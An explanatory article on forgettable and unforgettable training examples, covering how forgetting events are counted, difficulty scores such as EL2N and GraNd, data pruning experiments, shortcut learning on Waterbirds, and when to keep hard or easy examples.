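# Forgettable and unforgettable training examples: data pruning, learned shortcuts and rare cases

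## What forgettable and unforgettable examples are

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as photographs into cats and trucks, or emails into spam and non-spam. It learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct category, called the label. During training, the model goes over the same examples many times, and its answers can change. Researchers call an example unforgettable if the model gets it right at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards, which is true of many examples. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it wrong at least once after getting it right. There are also a few examples that the model never gets right.

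Forgettable examples are those a model repeatedly learns and then forgets during training. Removing them usually harms the model more than removing unforgettable examples, which it can often do without. The name "forgettable" can therefore mislead, because it suggests data that nobody would miss.

### Training, epoch by epoch

A neural network contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, the network makes predictions on a small batch of examples. The training program measures how far the predictions are from the labels, which is called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the case of 1,000 examples in batches of 50, which makes 20 steps per epoch. Small image networks may train for 200 epochs,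 while a large language model learning a new task may need only three.

Each training step updates the weights using only the current batch, but all examples share those weights. So a step that corrects the network on one picture of a truck can make it label another truck, which it had just classified correctly, as a car. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) say forgetting happens because updates on some examples hurt performance on others.

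NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fine-tuning* as a training step that starts from a pretrained model and adds information specific to a task or a domain. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, use a common method. They take image networks pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, add a new output layer, and train only that layer for five epochs with the rest frozen. Then they unfreeze the whole network and continue at a tenth of the learning rate, so that each step changes the weights less. Little changes during the frozen phase, but once all the weights are being updated, the network can misclassify examples it previously got right.

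### What counts as forgetting

The definitions that later work builds on come from Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*. Take one training example, and write accₜ = 1 if the network classifies it correctly at step t and accₜ = 0 if it does not. Then:

- A **learning event** happens when accₜ < accₜ₊₁, that is, when the answer goes from wrong to right.
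- A **forgetting event** happens when accₜ > accₜ₊₁, when it goes from right to wrong.
- An example is **unforgettable** if there is a first step t* at which the network gets it right, and acc stays at 1 from t* until training ends.
- An example is **forgettable** if it goes through at least one forgetting event.

The network never gets some examples right. These have no t*, so they can't be unforgettable, but the network can't forget them either, because it never learned them. Toneva and colleagues keep them separate, and when sorting a dataset they treat them as forgotten infinitely often, which puts them at the hard end. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues count them as forgettable, and in the language datasets they studied, most forgettable examples were either never learned or forgotten exactly once. A reported share of forgettable examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which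 definition was used.

Here are four invented examples, each checked at the end of six epochs (1 = right, 0 = wrong):

| Example | Epochs 1 to 6 | First right | Forgetting events | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 1 1 1 1 | epoch 2 | 0 | unforgettable |
| B | 0 0 0 1 1 1 | epoch 4 | 0 | unforgettable, though learned late |
| C | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | epoch 1 | 2 | forgettable |
| D | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | never | 0, sorted as infinite | never learned |

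Being learned early and never being forgotten are different properties. C is the first of the four examples that the network gets right, but it is the only one the network later forgets. The network gets B wrong for half the run, yet B ends up in the same class as A. The two properties are somewhat related in real data. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between how late an example is first learned and how often the network forgets it, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 the same ordering. But the forgettable examples included many that the network had learned within the first three or four presentations.

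D shows why examples the network never learns are given a count of infinity. A program that only counts changes from 1 to 0 gives D a zero, the same as A. If it then discards the examples with the lowest counts first, it removes those the network never learned along with those it learned best. Looking only at the final epoch doesn't distinguish C from A and B, because the network classifies all three correctly by then.

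(One should also read "never forgotten" as "not forgotten in this run". After first getting A right, the network has four more chances to lose it. With B it has two. Daga and Ramu put examples first learned within two epochs of the end into a category of their own, because there is too little to observe.)

Real traces look more like A and C than like gradual forgetting. In the four combinations of network and dataset that Daga and Ramu recorded, 55% to 77% of the examples stayed learned once the network had learned them, and 0% to 1.6% were never learned. The networks lost and regained nearly all the rest at least once. Among examples with at least one forgetting event, the chance of losing a correct one in a given epoch was 2% to 5%, and the chance of regaining a lost one was 47% to 70%. Examples that the network lost once and never regained made up less than 1% of the data.

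### Data pruning

Data pruning means removing training examples before training or fine-tuning a model. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) describe the usual experiment, in which researchers rank the examples by a score, remove a growing share of them in that order, and retrain on the rest to see how accuracy on fresh test data changes. The remaining examples are also called a coreset. The score is typically a difficulty score, which ranks how hard each example is for the model, and the number of forgetting events is one such score.

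Toneva and colleagues show examples of both kinds from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The unforgettable images they show are obvious, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones are ambiguous or odd. If a dataset already has hundreds of planes against clear skies, one more presumably adds little. Consistent with this, they could remove 30% of CIFAR-10, starting with the least-forgotten images, and get comparable test accuracy.

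"Comparable test accuracy" is an average, though. A model can score well by relying on a feature that happens to correlate with the label, because the examples where the two don't match are too few to lower the average much.

### Shortcuts, and the Waterbirds dataset

A core feature is part of the task and predicts the label wherever the model is used, like a bird's beak and feathers. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task, like the scenery behind the bird. A shortcut is a model's learned reliance on a spurious feature, although according to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), the literature treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous. Shortcuts are hard to detect because they also work on test data drawn in the same way as the training data. They fail on inputs where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

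The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset deliberately built to contain a shortcut, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of those images.

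Label and background together form four groups. Where the spurious feature agrees with the label, the examples are bias-aligned; where it disagrees, they are bias-conflicting, and many papers call these the minority examples. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, make the distinction exact with a ratio: how common a background is within a class, divided by how common it is overall, or P(a|y)/P(a). Above 1 the group is bias-aligned, below 1 it is bias-conflicting. The training set has 4,795 images, of which 56 are waterbirds on land. That implies roughly 1,120 waterbirds in all and water behind about 26% of the images, which gives these approximate values:

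| Group | Share of its class | Ratio | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 3.7 | bias-aligned |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 0.07 | bias-conflicting |
| Landbird on land | 95% | 1.3 | bias-aligned |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 0.2 | bias-conflicting |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary image network on Waterbirds, the network scored 97.3% on average on the test set and 60.0% on its worst group. The average can hide poor accuracy on a small group because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land have about 1.2% of the weight, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose only about 1.2 points. The problem also occurs without pasted pictures. On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, the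 same kind of training gave 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images.

By the end of training, the Waterbirds network classified every *training* image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted those images without learning something that carried over to new ones. As with example C in the toy table, the results at the end of training don't show a difference that may have been visible earlier.

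*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to explain why a network would learn the background before the bird. A rule about water takes less information to state than a rule about anatomy, so it gives the shorter overall description of the labels until there is enough data that correcting its mistakes takes more information than the simpler rule saves. *Position* (2026) cautions that networks may actually favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in the data people collect.

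Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, observed this on Waterbirds. They separated bird from background by hand and recorded the network's output for each part every few epochs. The output for the background settled much sooner. They also prove, for a simplified network in which the spurious feature is strong and common enough, that early in training the expected loss is below log 2 on bias-aligned examples and above log 2 on bias-conflicting ones. (With two classes, log 2 is the loss of a fifty-fifty guess.) The background alone can therefore make an ordinary gull in front of a forest score as hard and an unusual gull over the sea score as easy. The proof is relevant to scores that rise with the loss. A count of forgetting events does not always do so, and whether it is biased in the same way would need to be measured.

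### Losing an old task, and deliberate unlearning

The more familiar kind of forgetting in machine learning is catastrophic forgetting, which *CapTrack* (2026) defines as the degradation of earlier knowledge during training on new data. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure it by counting test questions that a language model answers correctly before a new training stage and incorrectly after it. They write this change as 1→0, like a forgetting event. But they compare answers to public test questions before and after a whole training stage, whereas a forgetting event concerns one training example between two checks within a single run.

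Daga and Ramu say the two kinds of forgetting "share a name and little else", but Toneva and colleagues, who thought of each batch as a small task, ran an experiment that supports a link. They split 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at random into two halves and trained a network on the halves in turn, 20 epochs at a time. The network lost some accuracy on whichever half it was not training on, even though both halves came from the same source. When they split the images by forgetting record instead, accuracy fell much more on the forgettable half, and it barely fell on the unforgettable half while the network trained on the other. These results make it plausible that both kinds of forgetting happen because updates for some data undo what the network learned from other data. They don't justify using a count of forgetting events to measure how well a model retains old skills.

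Developers use unlearning on purpose, for instance when a person asks a company to delete their data. The classic goal is a model equivalent to one trained without the chosen examples. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose calling that "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the chosen examples are only samples. Success in either sense is different from a forgetting event. After perfect untraining, the model may still classify the removed examples correctly because similar ones remain in the data. Pruning and untraining both aim for a model trained on everything except a certain set, but in pruning the developer picks the set hoping that its absence won't matter.

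### What a person pruning data has to answer

That hope rests on three questions, and a forgetting count by itself settles none of them.

Freese and Theunissen stress that whether an example is redundant depends on what else is in the training set. One image of a plane in a clear sky is dispensable while there are hundreds of others like it, but not once most of those are gone.

An example with a high forgetting count may be a rare but genuine case, a mislabeled example (label noise), or a bias-conflicting example, which contradicts a shortcut. One would want to keep the rare cases, drop or correct the mislabeled ones, and perhaps give the bias-conflicting ones extra weight.

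Removing examples from Waterbirds could hurt accuracy on waterbirds on land, a group of just 56 images. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on progressively smaller subsets of the dataset, chosen at random rather than by a difficulty score. Average accuracy stayed high even for very small subsets, while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. They could measure this drop because the backgrounds in Waterbirds are labeled. In most datasets, nobody has recorded the spurious feature, so there are no groups for which to compute worst-group accuracy.

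## Recording forgetting and other difficulty scores

A forgetting event is a change from one weight update to the next, so catching every one would mean classifying the whole training set after each update. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, training for 200 epochs with 128 images per batch takes about 78,000 updates, so this would require 3.9 billion predictions. Toneva and colleagues instead check an example only when it comes up in a batch. This requires 10 million predictions, all of which ordinary training already produces.

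### The counting algorithm

For each example, the program stores whether the network's last answer was right (`last`) and the number of forgetting events so far (`count`):

```
for every example i:  last[i] = 0,  count[i] = 0
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch
    for every example i in the batch:
        now = 1 if the network classifies i correctly, otherwise 0
        if last[i] = 1 and now = 0:  add 1 to count[i]
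        last[i] = now
    update the weights on the batch
```

Because `last` starts at 0, the first check of an example can record learning but not forgetting. On later checks, the counter goes up only if the stored answer was right and the new one is wrong. The new answer then replaces the stored one. The weight update comes last, so when an example comes up again, the check shows whether the network still gets it right after typically some 390 updates on other batches. A check straight after the update would mostly show whether the update had worked.

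The count is a lower bound because the program checks an example only when it comes up in training. Suppose the network classifies a picture of a truck correctly in epoch 10, misclassifies it a hundred steps later, and classifies it correctly again by the time it comes up in epoch 11. The program compares a 1 with a 1 and doesn't count the forgetting in between.

Identifying never-learned examples takes no extra storage. If an example finishes with both `count` and `last` at 0, the network got it wrong at every check, because a change from right to wrong would have raised `count`.

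Over 200 epochs, an example can have at most 100 forgetting events, so its counter fits in one byte. Together with the bit for `last`, all of CIFAR-10 needs about 56 kilobytes. *Coresets from Trajectories* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy, 2025) compares the resources that many selection methods need, and forgetting counts are among the lightest in storage. A method that compares every pair of examples needs space that grows with the square of the dataset's size. Most of the computation for forgetting counts is in the training run. Toneva and colleagues took 2 hours to train ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, on one graphics processor, and someone who wants only the ranking has to complete that run before starting the main one.

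To record forgetting, Daga and Ramu instead classify the entire training set at the end of every epoch, with augmentation (random cropping, flipping or recoloring of the training images) switched off. In the batch version, the network classifies the altered image, so it may get an example wrong because of an awkward crop. A separate pass avoids that but requires more computation. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that training on an example takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, so one extra pass per epoch adds about a third.

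### How repeatable the counts are

Toneva and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the batches. Forgetting counts from pairs of seeds had an average correlation of 89.2%. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five and summed each example's counts within each group, the two sets of sums had a correlation of 97.6%.

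The higher number is expected if each run is a noisy measurement of the same underlying quantity. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing predicts the correlation between sums of k measurements with independent errors as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single measurements. With r = 0.892 and k = 5, it gives 0.976.

They also ran 100 seeds and averaged the results in groups of five. The averages varied little for the least-forgotten examples, which pruning removes first, so one can rank those examples with some confidence.

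"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" tested whether random weight changes could explain the forgetting counts. The test used a copy of the network with the same starting weights. Each step shuffled the values in the original network's normal update and applied the result to the copy, so the copy's weights moved by similar amounts but in meaningless directions. The copy forgot examples at most twice, and mostly less than once on average, so random changes are an unlikely explanation for high counts. But the test is weaker than it sounds, because a network trained on meaningless updates presumably learns little and so has little to forget.

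The ranking also settles well before training ends. After 75 of the 200 epochs, it was very close to the final ranking, and 25 epochs gave a reasonable approximation. Some of this agreement is guaranteed because the final count includes the events from the first 75 epochs. The learning rate also dropped to a fifth of its previous value at epoch 60, so the ranking might settle at a different point with another schedule.

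Finally, they tested whether the counts transfer between networks. Training a small network with two convolutional layers identified largely the same unforgettable images as training ResNet18. They then used ResNet18's ranking to prune the data for WideResNet, a larger network that takes 8 hours to train, and it performed almost as well with 30% of the images removed. The borrowed ranking was therefore good enough for pruning, although WideResNet might have ranked the images differently.

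### EL2N and GraNd

Even 25 epochs is a lot of training to compute a score. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) proposed two scores that require evaluating each example only once, early in training.

EL2N is the length of the error vector. Write p for the network's predicted probabilities and y for the correct answer, with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Then

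EL2N = ‖p − y‖, averaged over several training runs.

If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is the true one, the errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14, and the square root, about 0.37, is the EL2N score. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would give an EL2N of about 0.73. A forgetting count would treat the two predictions the same because both are correct.

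The maximum is √2, about 1.41, when the network puts all its probability on one wrong class. A wrong label can also cause this. In *BERT on a Data Diet*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2022) found a news item labeled "business" about the rapper Snoop Dogg joining a college football practice. The model predicted "sports", and the item scored 1.413.

GraNd, short for gradient norm, is the length of the gradient of the loss on one example, again averaged over runs. The gradient lists how much the loss would change with each weight. The argument for using it considers a single training step. If one leaves example j out of the step, the rate at which the loss falls on any other example changes by at most

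c × ‖gradient on j‖,

where c doesn't depend on j. So an example with a small gradient can't have much influence on the others at that step. The reverse doesn't follow, since large gradients from different examples can cancel out.

EL2N approximates GraNd. The gradient on an example is the sum, over the classes, of each class's error times the gradient of the network's raw output for that class. If those output gradients are roughly perpendicular and similar in length, the length of the sum is roughly proportional to ‖p − y‖. Paul and colleagues found that the approximation works after a few epochs. EL2N is easier to calculate because it needs only the predictions.

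Pruning by EL2N scores from epoch 20, averaged over ten runs, was competitive with pruning by forgetting counts from all 200 epochs. Scores from a single run gave worse subsets, but averaging 10 to 20 runs was enough. Ten runs of 20 epochs take 200 epochs in total, as many as one complete forgetting run, so EL2N saves much computation only when the forgetting counts are also averaged over several runs. Freese and Theunissen, for example, average both scores over ten models, which takes 2,000 epochs for forgetting and 200 for EL2N.

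The original paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training, with random weights. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, tried to repeat this on CIFAR-10, using an updated version of the original code and a separate, much faster implementation. Kirsch replicated the results for EL2N at epoch 20 and for GraNd later in training, but GraNd at initialization did no better than removing images at random.

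He also worked out that GraNd at initialization mainly measures the length of the input, which for an image is the overall size of its pixel values. In a simple linear classifier, the gradient's length is ‖p − y‖ times the input's length. Before training, the network's predictions are about equally uninformative for every image, so the gradient's length varies mainly with the input's length. On CIFAR-10, GraNd at initialization correlated strongly with input length.

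The original result came from a bug in Flax, the software library Paul and colleagues used. When their program tried to load the network saved at step 0, Flax treated the 0 as a missing value and loaded the latest network instead, so the "untrained" scores came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

(Kirsch writes EL2N without the square root, which would make the example above 0.14. For one run, this doesn't change the order of the examples, but it can once one averages. An example with error lengths of 0.1 and 0.9 in two runs has a mean of 0.5, below one with 0.6 in both. With squared lengths, the means are 0.41 and 0.36, and the order flips.)

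### Different runs rank different examples as hard

Difficulty scores can correlate highly over a whole dataset and still vary a lot for individual examples. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained ResNet-20, another small image network, 40 times on CIFAR-10 and calculated several scores, including forgetting counts, EL2N and GraNd. They then compared the average scores from one set of five runs with those from another set of five.

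Depending on the score, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places. If the data is split in half by difficulty, 5% to 20% of the images end up in a different half the second time. This is compatible with the 97.6% that Toneva and colleagues found. Many images have nearly the same score, so a little noise can move one past thousands of others. The scores of hard images also tended to vary more between runs.

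About 85% of the variation among the averaged scores lay along a single dimension, which Kwok and colleagues take to be a shared notion of difficulty. But when they used that dimension to combine the scores into one, the result was about as noisy as the individual scores.

Difficulty scores also depend on the network. Kwok and colleagues compared ResNets with VGG networks, an older design, and varied the width and depth of both. Many images became significantly easier or harder when the network changed, and the differences were larger between the two designs than between, for example, a shallow and a deep ResNet. For most scores, the values for eight images were enough to tell without error whether a run had used VGG-16 or ResNet-20.

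Paul and colleagues, on the other hand, concluded that the EL2N ranking is a property of the dataset, because VGG13 performed equally well whether they pruned its training data with its own scores or with ResNet18's. Both findings can be right, since test accuracy may hardly depend on which of many similar images one keeps. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) checked this directly on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. Accuracy after pruning was 86.04% when the three scoring networks were retrained with new seeds, against 85.93% with the original ones. The instability matters more to someone who wants to search the top of the list for wrong labels or rare cases.

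Daga and Ramu studied the same problem in fine-tuning. One of their datasets has 2,064 retinal scans from 820 patients. The scans fall into seven diagnostic categories, and the largest category is 56 times the size of the smallest. The other dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They fine-tuned two networks, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small (a transformer, a quite different design), for up to 50 epochs. They kept the training set fixed and used ten seeds to isolate the randomness of training.

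Besides counting forgetting events, they gave each example a decay constant, the rate of the exponential curve that best fits its record once the network has learned it. The curve fits badly, since the networks usually relearn what they forget, and Daga and Ramu now recommend the plain count. But their comparison between the two networks uses the decay constant. These are the rank correlations, where 1 would mean the same order:

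| Dataset and network | Counts, two runs | Decay constants, two runs | Decay constants, ResNet-18 against DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, ResNet-18 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Retina, DeiT-Small | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Birds, DeiT-Small | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

So the signal is real but moderate, and it is weaker across architectures than within one. ResNet-18 also trained for longer, but the gap remained when all runs were cut to the same length. The two networks agreed most on the most fragile examples. The most fragile 10% of images for each network overlapped by about 45% on the retinal scans and 25% on the birds, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

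These correlations are far below the 89.2% from Toneva and colleagues, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Toneva and colleagues correlated the counts themselves, so examples with very high counts strongly affect the result. Daga and Ramu correlated ranks, in runs at most a quarter as long, and more than half of their examples had no forgetting events.

An earlier version of their paper reported that forgetting wasn't reproducible, with correlations between 0.002 and 0.137. The correlations were this low because of a bug. Each seed drew a different training set in a different order, but the analysis matched images by their position in the list, so it was mostly comparing unrelated images. Matching the same runs by filename gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.53.

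The number of training images for a diagnosis didn't predict how forgettable those images were. With ResNet-18, the smallest class, retinal artery occlusion, had only 19 training images, and 87.5% of them were unforgettable. For retinal vein occlusion, with 72 images, 34.2% were unforgettable. However, Daga and Ramu showed the network images from rare classes more often to make up for the imbalance, so the result may not hold in ordinary training.

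They also tried showing fragile examples more often. This did not significantly beat uniform sampling in any of 48 comparisons after correction for multiple tests, even when the most fragile examples were 28 times as likely to be sampled as the least fragile. With three seeds per method, they could detect only differences of about four percentage points or more, so they may have missed a smaller benefit.

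### Fine-tuning leaves little to count

Many people fine-tune for only three to five epochs. With one check per epoch, an example can have at most one forgetting event in three epochs and two in five. Five epochs therefore allow only four results: zero, one, or two forgetting events, or never learned. Most of the ranking is therefore ties, which Toneva and colleagues break at random.

Pretraining increases the share of examples tied at zero forgetting events. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, counted forgetting on CoNLL03, a dataset for finding names of people, places and organizations in text. BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, forgot about 3% of the examples it had learned, so about 97% of them tie at zero when ranked by forgetting. The same model without pretraining forgot about 10%, and a bi-LSTM,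 an older type of network, forgot 78%.

EL2N still distinguishes between examples in this situation, but it can be unreliable if calculated too early. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for five epochs on classifying news by topic and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Subsets chosen using scores from the first part of the first epoch were sometimes worse than random ones. In the sentence task, the high-scoring examples came disproportionately from some labels, perhaps because the new output layer hadn't yet learned to use all the labels evenly. The researchers recommend waiting for at least one full epoch before calculating the scores.

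Daga and Ramu found another predictor that takes little compute, an example's loss after five epochs with the pretrained layers frozen. This loss correlated with the example's decay constant in a different run at 0.29 to 0.43. In some of their settings, it predicted the constant nearly as well as a complete second run did.

### Which model, how many runs, and when to stop

A proxy model that needs little compute is usually good enough for removing a share of the easy examples. Nagaraj and colleagues found this on ImageNet too, using a score they developed that measures how closely an example's loss follows the loss on held-out data. Larger networks trained on subsets chosen with ResNet-18 came within 1% of the accuracy they reached on subsets chosen with scores from the larger networks themselves. It is safer to use the same architecture when looking for the examples that a given model struggles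 with.

Noisier scores need more runs. The Spearman–Brown formula suggests that Daga and Ramu would need to add up roughly 7 to 16 runs for their counts to reach a correlation of 0.9, though this is only a rough guide because the formula isn't meant for ranks. EL2N on BERT needs fewer. Fayyaz and colleagues found that one seed had a correlation of 0.93 with the mean of five, and two seeds had 0.97. Each seed is part of that mean, which raises the correlation, so two separate seeds probably have a correlation of around 0.83 with each other.

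More training runs don't help if the problem is in how difficulty is measured. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) covers language models trained by reinforcement learning, where a problem's difficulty label depends on a sample of the model's responses. Drawing new responses from the same trained model reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between separately trained models. Random crops could have a similar effect on difficulty scores for image classifiers, and scoring the unaltered images would remove it without another training run.

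Extra runs can also take more time than pruning saves. Five full runs of ResNet18 take 10 hours, while training WideResNet on all of CIFAR-10 takes 8. Stopping each ResNet18 run after 25 epochs would cut the total to 1.25 hours. Someone already tuning hyperparameters can reuse those runs to compute the scores. Paul and colleagues averaged EL2N over nine networks with different learning rates and weight decay, and the scores worked as well as those from nine networks with the best settings.

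Before using any of these scores, it is worth checking that the program matches examples between runs by filename or another fixed identifier, and comparing the chosen subset with a random one of the same size. Checking the identifiers would have exposed the matching bug in Daga and Ramu's first version. Neither check would have caught the Flax bug, because scores from a trained network beat random pruning. Kirsch found the Flax bug only because he suspected that gradients at initialization mostly reflect the size of the input.

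## How many never-forgotten examples can be removed

To prune by forgetting, researchers remove the least-forgotten examples first, retrain the network, and plot its test accuracy against the share removed. They also plot a second curve for networks trained on random subsets of the same sizes. They need this comparison to see how much of the result comes from selecting examples by forgetting, because when a dataset has a lot of surplus data, almost any pruning will leave accuracy about the same.

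### Removing the least-forgotten images

Toneva and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST has the same digits with every image's pixels shuffled in the same way, which destroys local patterns such as the bar of a 7. CIFAR-100 has as many photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 categories instead of ten.

| Dataset | Unforgettable images | Share of training set | Share removed without loss |
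|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55,012 | 91.7% | 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | 45,181 | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,628 | 31.3% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,809 | 7.6% | 8% |

In the first three rows, an image counts only if it was unforgettable in all five training runs. On CIFAR-10, removing 35% of the images lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing images at random instead made accuracy fall quickly.

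The last two columns nearly agree for the photographs but not for the digits, where the network still needed some of the unforgettable images. Removing 80% of MNIST leaves 12,000 images, and only 4,988 images in the whole dataset were outside the unforgettable group. The smallest subset that kept full accuracy therefore still contained about 7,000 unforgettable digits. The same calculation gives about 15,000 for permuted MNIST.

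CIFAR-100 has so few unforgettable images partly because it is a harder task. It also has only 500 images per category, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so each image has fewer others that could replace it.

In another test on CIFAR-10, Toneva and colleagues removed one block of 5,000 images at a time, moving from the least forgotten images to the most forgotten, and trained on the other 45,000. Over most of the range, test accuracy fell more when the missing block had a higher forgetting count. But it fell less for the most forgotten blocks, and the researchers suspect that some of those images are outliers or have wrong labels and make the network worse. Pruning that starts with the least forgotten images removes these last.

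The alternating-training experiment described earlier suggests why the network can do without so many unforgettable images. Training only on forgettable images largely preserved accuracy on unforgettable ones, but training only on unforgettable images did not preserve accuracy on forgettable ones. This held whichever kind the network trained on first. Toneva and colleagues conclude that forgettable examples can "support" unforgettable ones.

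But the network had already trained on the images it was being tested on, so the experiment measures how well a network retains unforgettable images. Classifying them correctly without ever having trained on them could be harder. Retraining from scratch on a pruned dataset tests whether a network can do this.

### Are forgettable examples support vectors?

A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The points at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, determine where the boundary goes. Deleting all the other points and retraining produces exactly the same boundary.

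Toneva and colleagues think forgettable examples play a similar role in neural networks. They cite a 2017 proof by Soudry and colleagues that ordinary gradient training of a linear classifier also leads to the widest-gap boundary if a flat boundary can separate the classes. They also measured how wrong the network was each time it forgot an image, using the gap between its highest output for another class and its output for the correct class. The gap tended to be larger for images the network forgot more often, with a rank correlation of 0.74 in absolute value.

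The analogy with support vectors is inexact in several ways. The proof covers linear classifiers, while the experiments used deep networks. The evidence about margins is also ambiguous, because support vectors lie close to the boundary and one might expect a network to misclassify such examples by only a small margin. A support vector machine performs just as well without any of the other points, whereas the MNIST network needed some thousands of its unforgettable digits.

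### Pruning almost the whole dataset

Freese and Theunissen extended the curves until almost no training data was left. They used forgetting counts and EL2N on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset with ten classes of random points, and trained three networks for each point on each curve. With either score, they could remove roughly 90% of MNIST and 40% of both CIFAR-10 and the artificial data with negligible loss of accuracy.

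Random removal did almost as well. At these levels of pruning, choosing examples by score rather than at random improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by less on the other two datasets. Whether 2 points is a lot depends on the starting accuracy. The network that Toneva and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 misclassified 3.99% of test images, so 2 more points of error would increase its mistakes by about half.

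When only a very small share of the data remained, random subsets were consistently better than those chosen by either score. Freese and Theunissen also reversed the rankings, removing the most forgotten examples first. This made little difference at moderate pruning. At extreme pruning, keeping the examples ranked least important worked better than keeping those ranked most important, though random subsets were better than both.

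They explain this by redundancy, which depends on what else is in the training set. If pruning by score removes all the ordinary pictures of planes, the network has no examples to learn from of what an ordinary plane looks like. Random removal takes some pictures of every kind, so a few ordinary planes usually remain.

Removing many examples can raise the error rate by much more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. Suppose, hypothetically, that a network's error rate on one kind of image is 1/n when the training set has n images of that kind. With 100 images, the error rate is 1%, and removing any one of them raises it by about 0.01 percentage points. Adding up 99 such increases gives about 1 point, but with only one image left, the error rate is 100%. Ranking all the examples once on the full dataset and then removing many of them together involves the same mistake.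 Scoring the remaining examples again after each cut would help, but each new set of scores requires more training.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning is generally unsuitable when one keeps 30% of the data or less, and its abstract cites experiments from 2022 in which random pruning beat most other methods in that range. The share kept can't be the whole story, however. Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, pruned 95% of a million computer-generated images in the CIFAR-100 categories. They used dynamic uncertainty, a score that measures how much the network's probability for the correct label varies during training. The resulting network reached 71.4% accuracy, against 67.4% with random pruning. The remaining 5% was 50,000 images, as many as the entire original CIFAR-100. (The researchers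 think the score also filtered out some bad generated images, so abundance may not explain the full difference.)

### Keep hard examples when data is plentiful, easy ones when it is scarce

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out mathematically how the best choice depends on the amount of data. Their model is simple enough to solve. Each input x is a list of N random numbers. A fixed list of weights T, called the teacher, gives every input its label:

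y = sign(T · x).

A second classifier of the same form, the student, is trained on P labeled examples to recover T. Its test error is the angle between its weights and T, divided by 180°. An example is easy if it is far from the teacher's boundary, where T · x = 0, and hard if it is close. An example's margin is |T · x|. The experimenter keeps a fraction f of the examples, chosen by margin, and trains a new student on them.

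Which examples to keep depends on the number of examples per weight, P/N. When P/N is large, keeping the hardest examples gives a much lower error than keeping a random subset of the same size. When P/N is small, keeping the hardest examples is worse than keeping a random subset, and it is better to keep the easiest.

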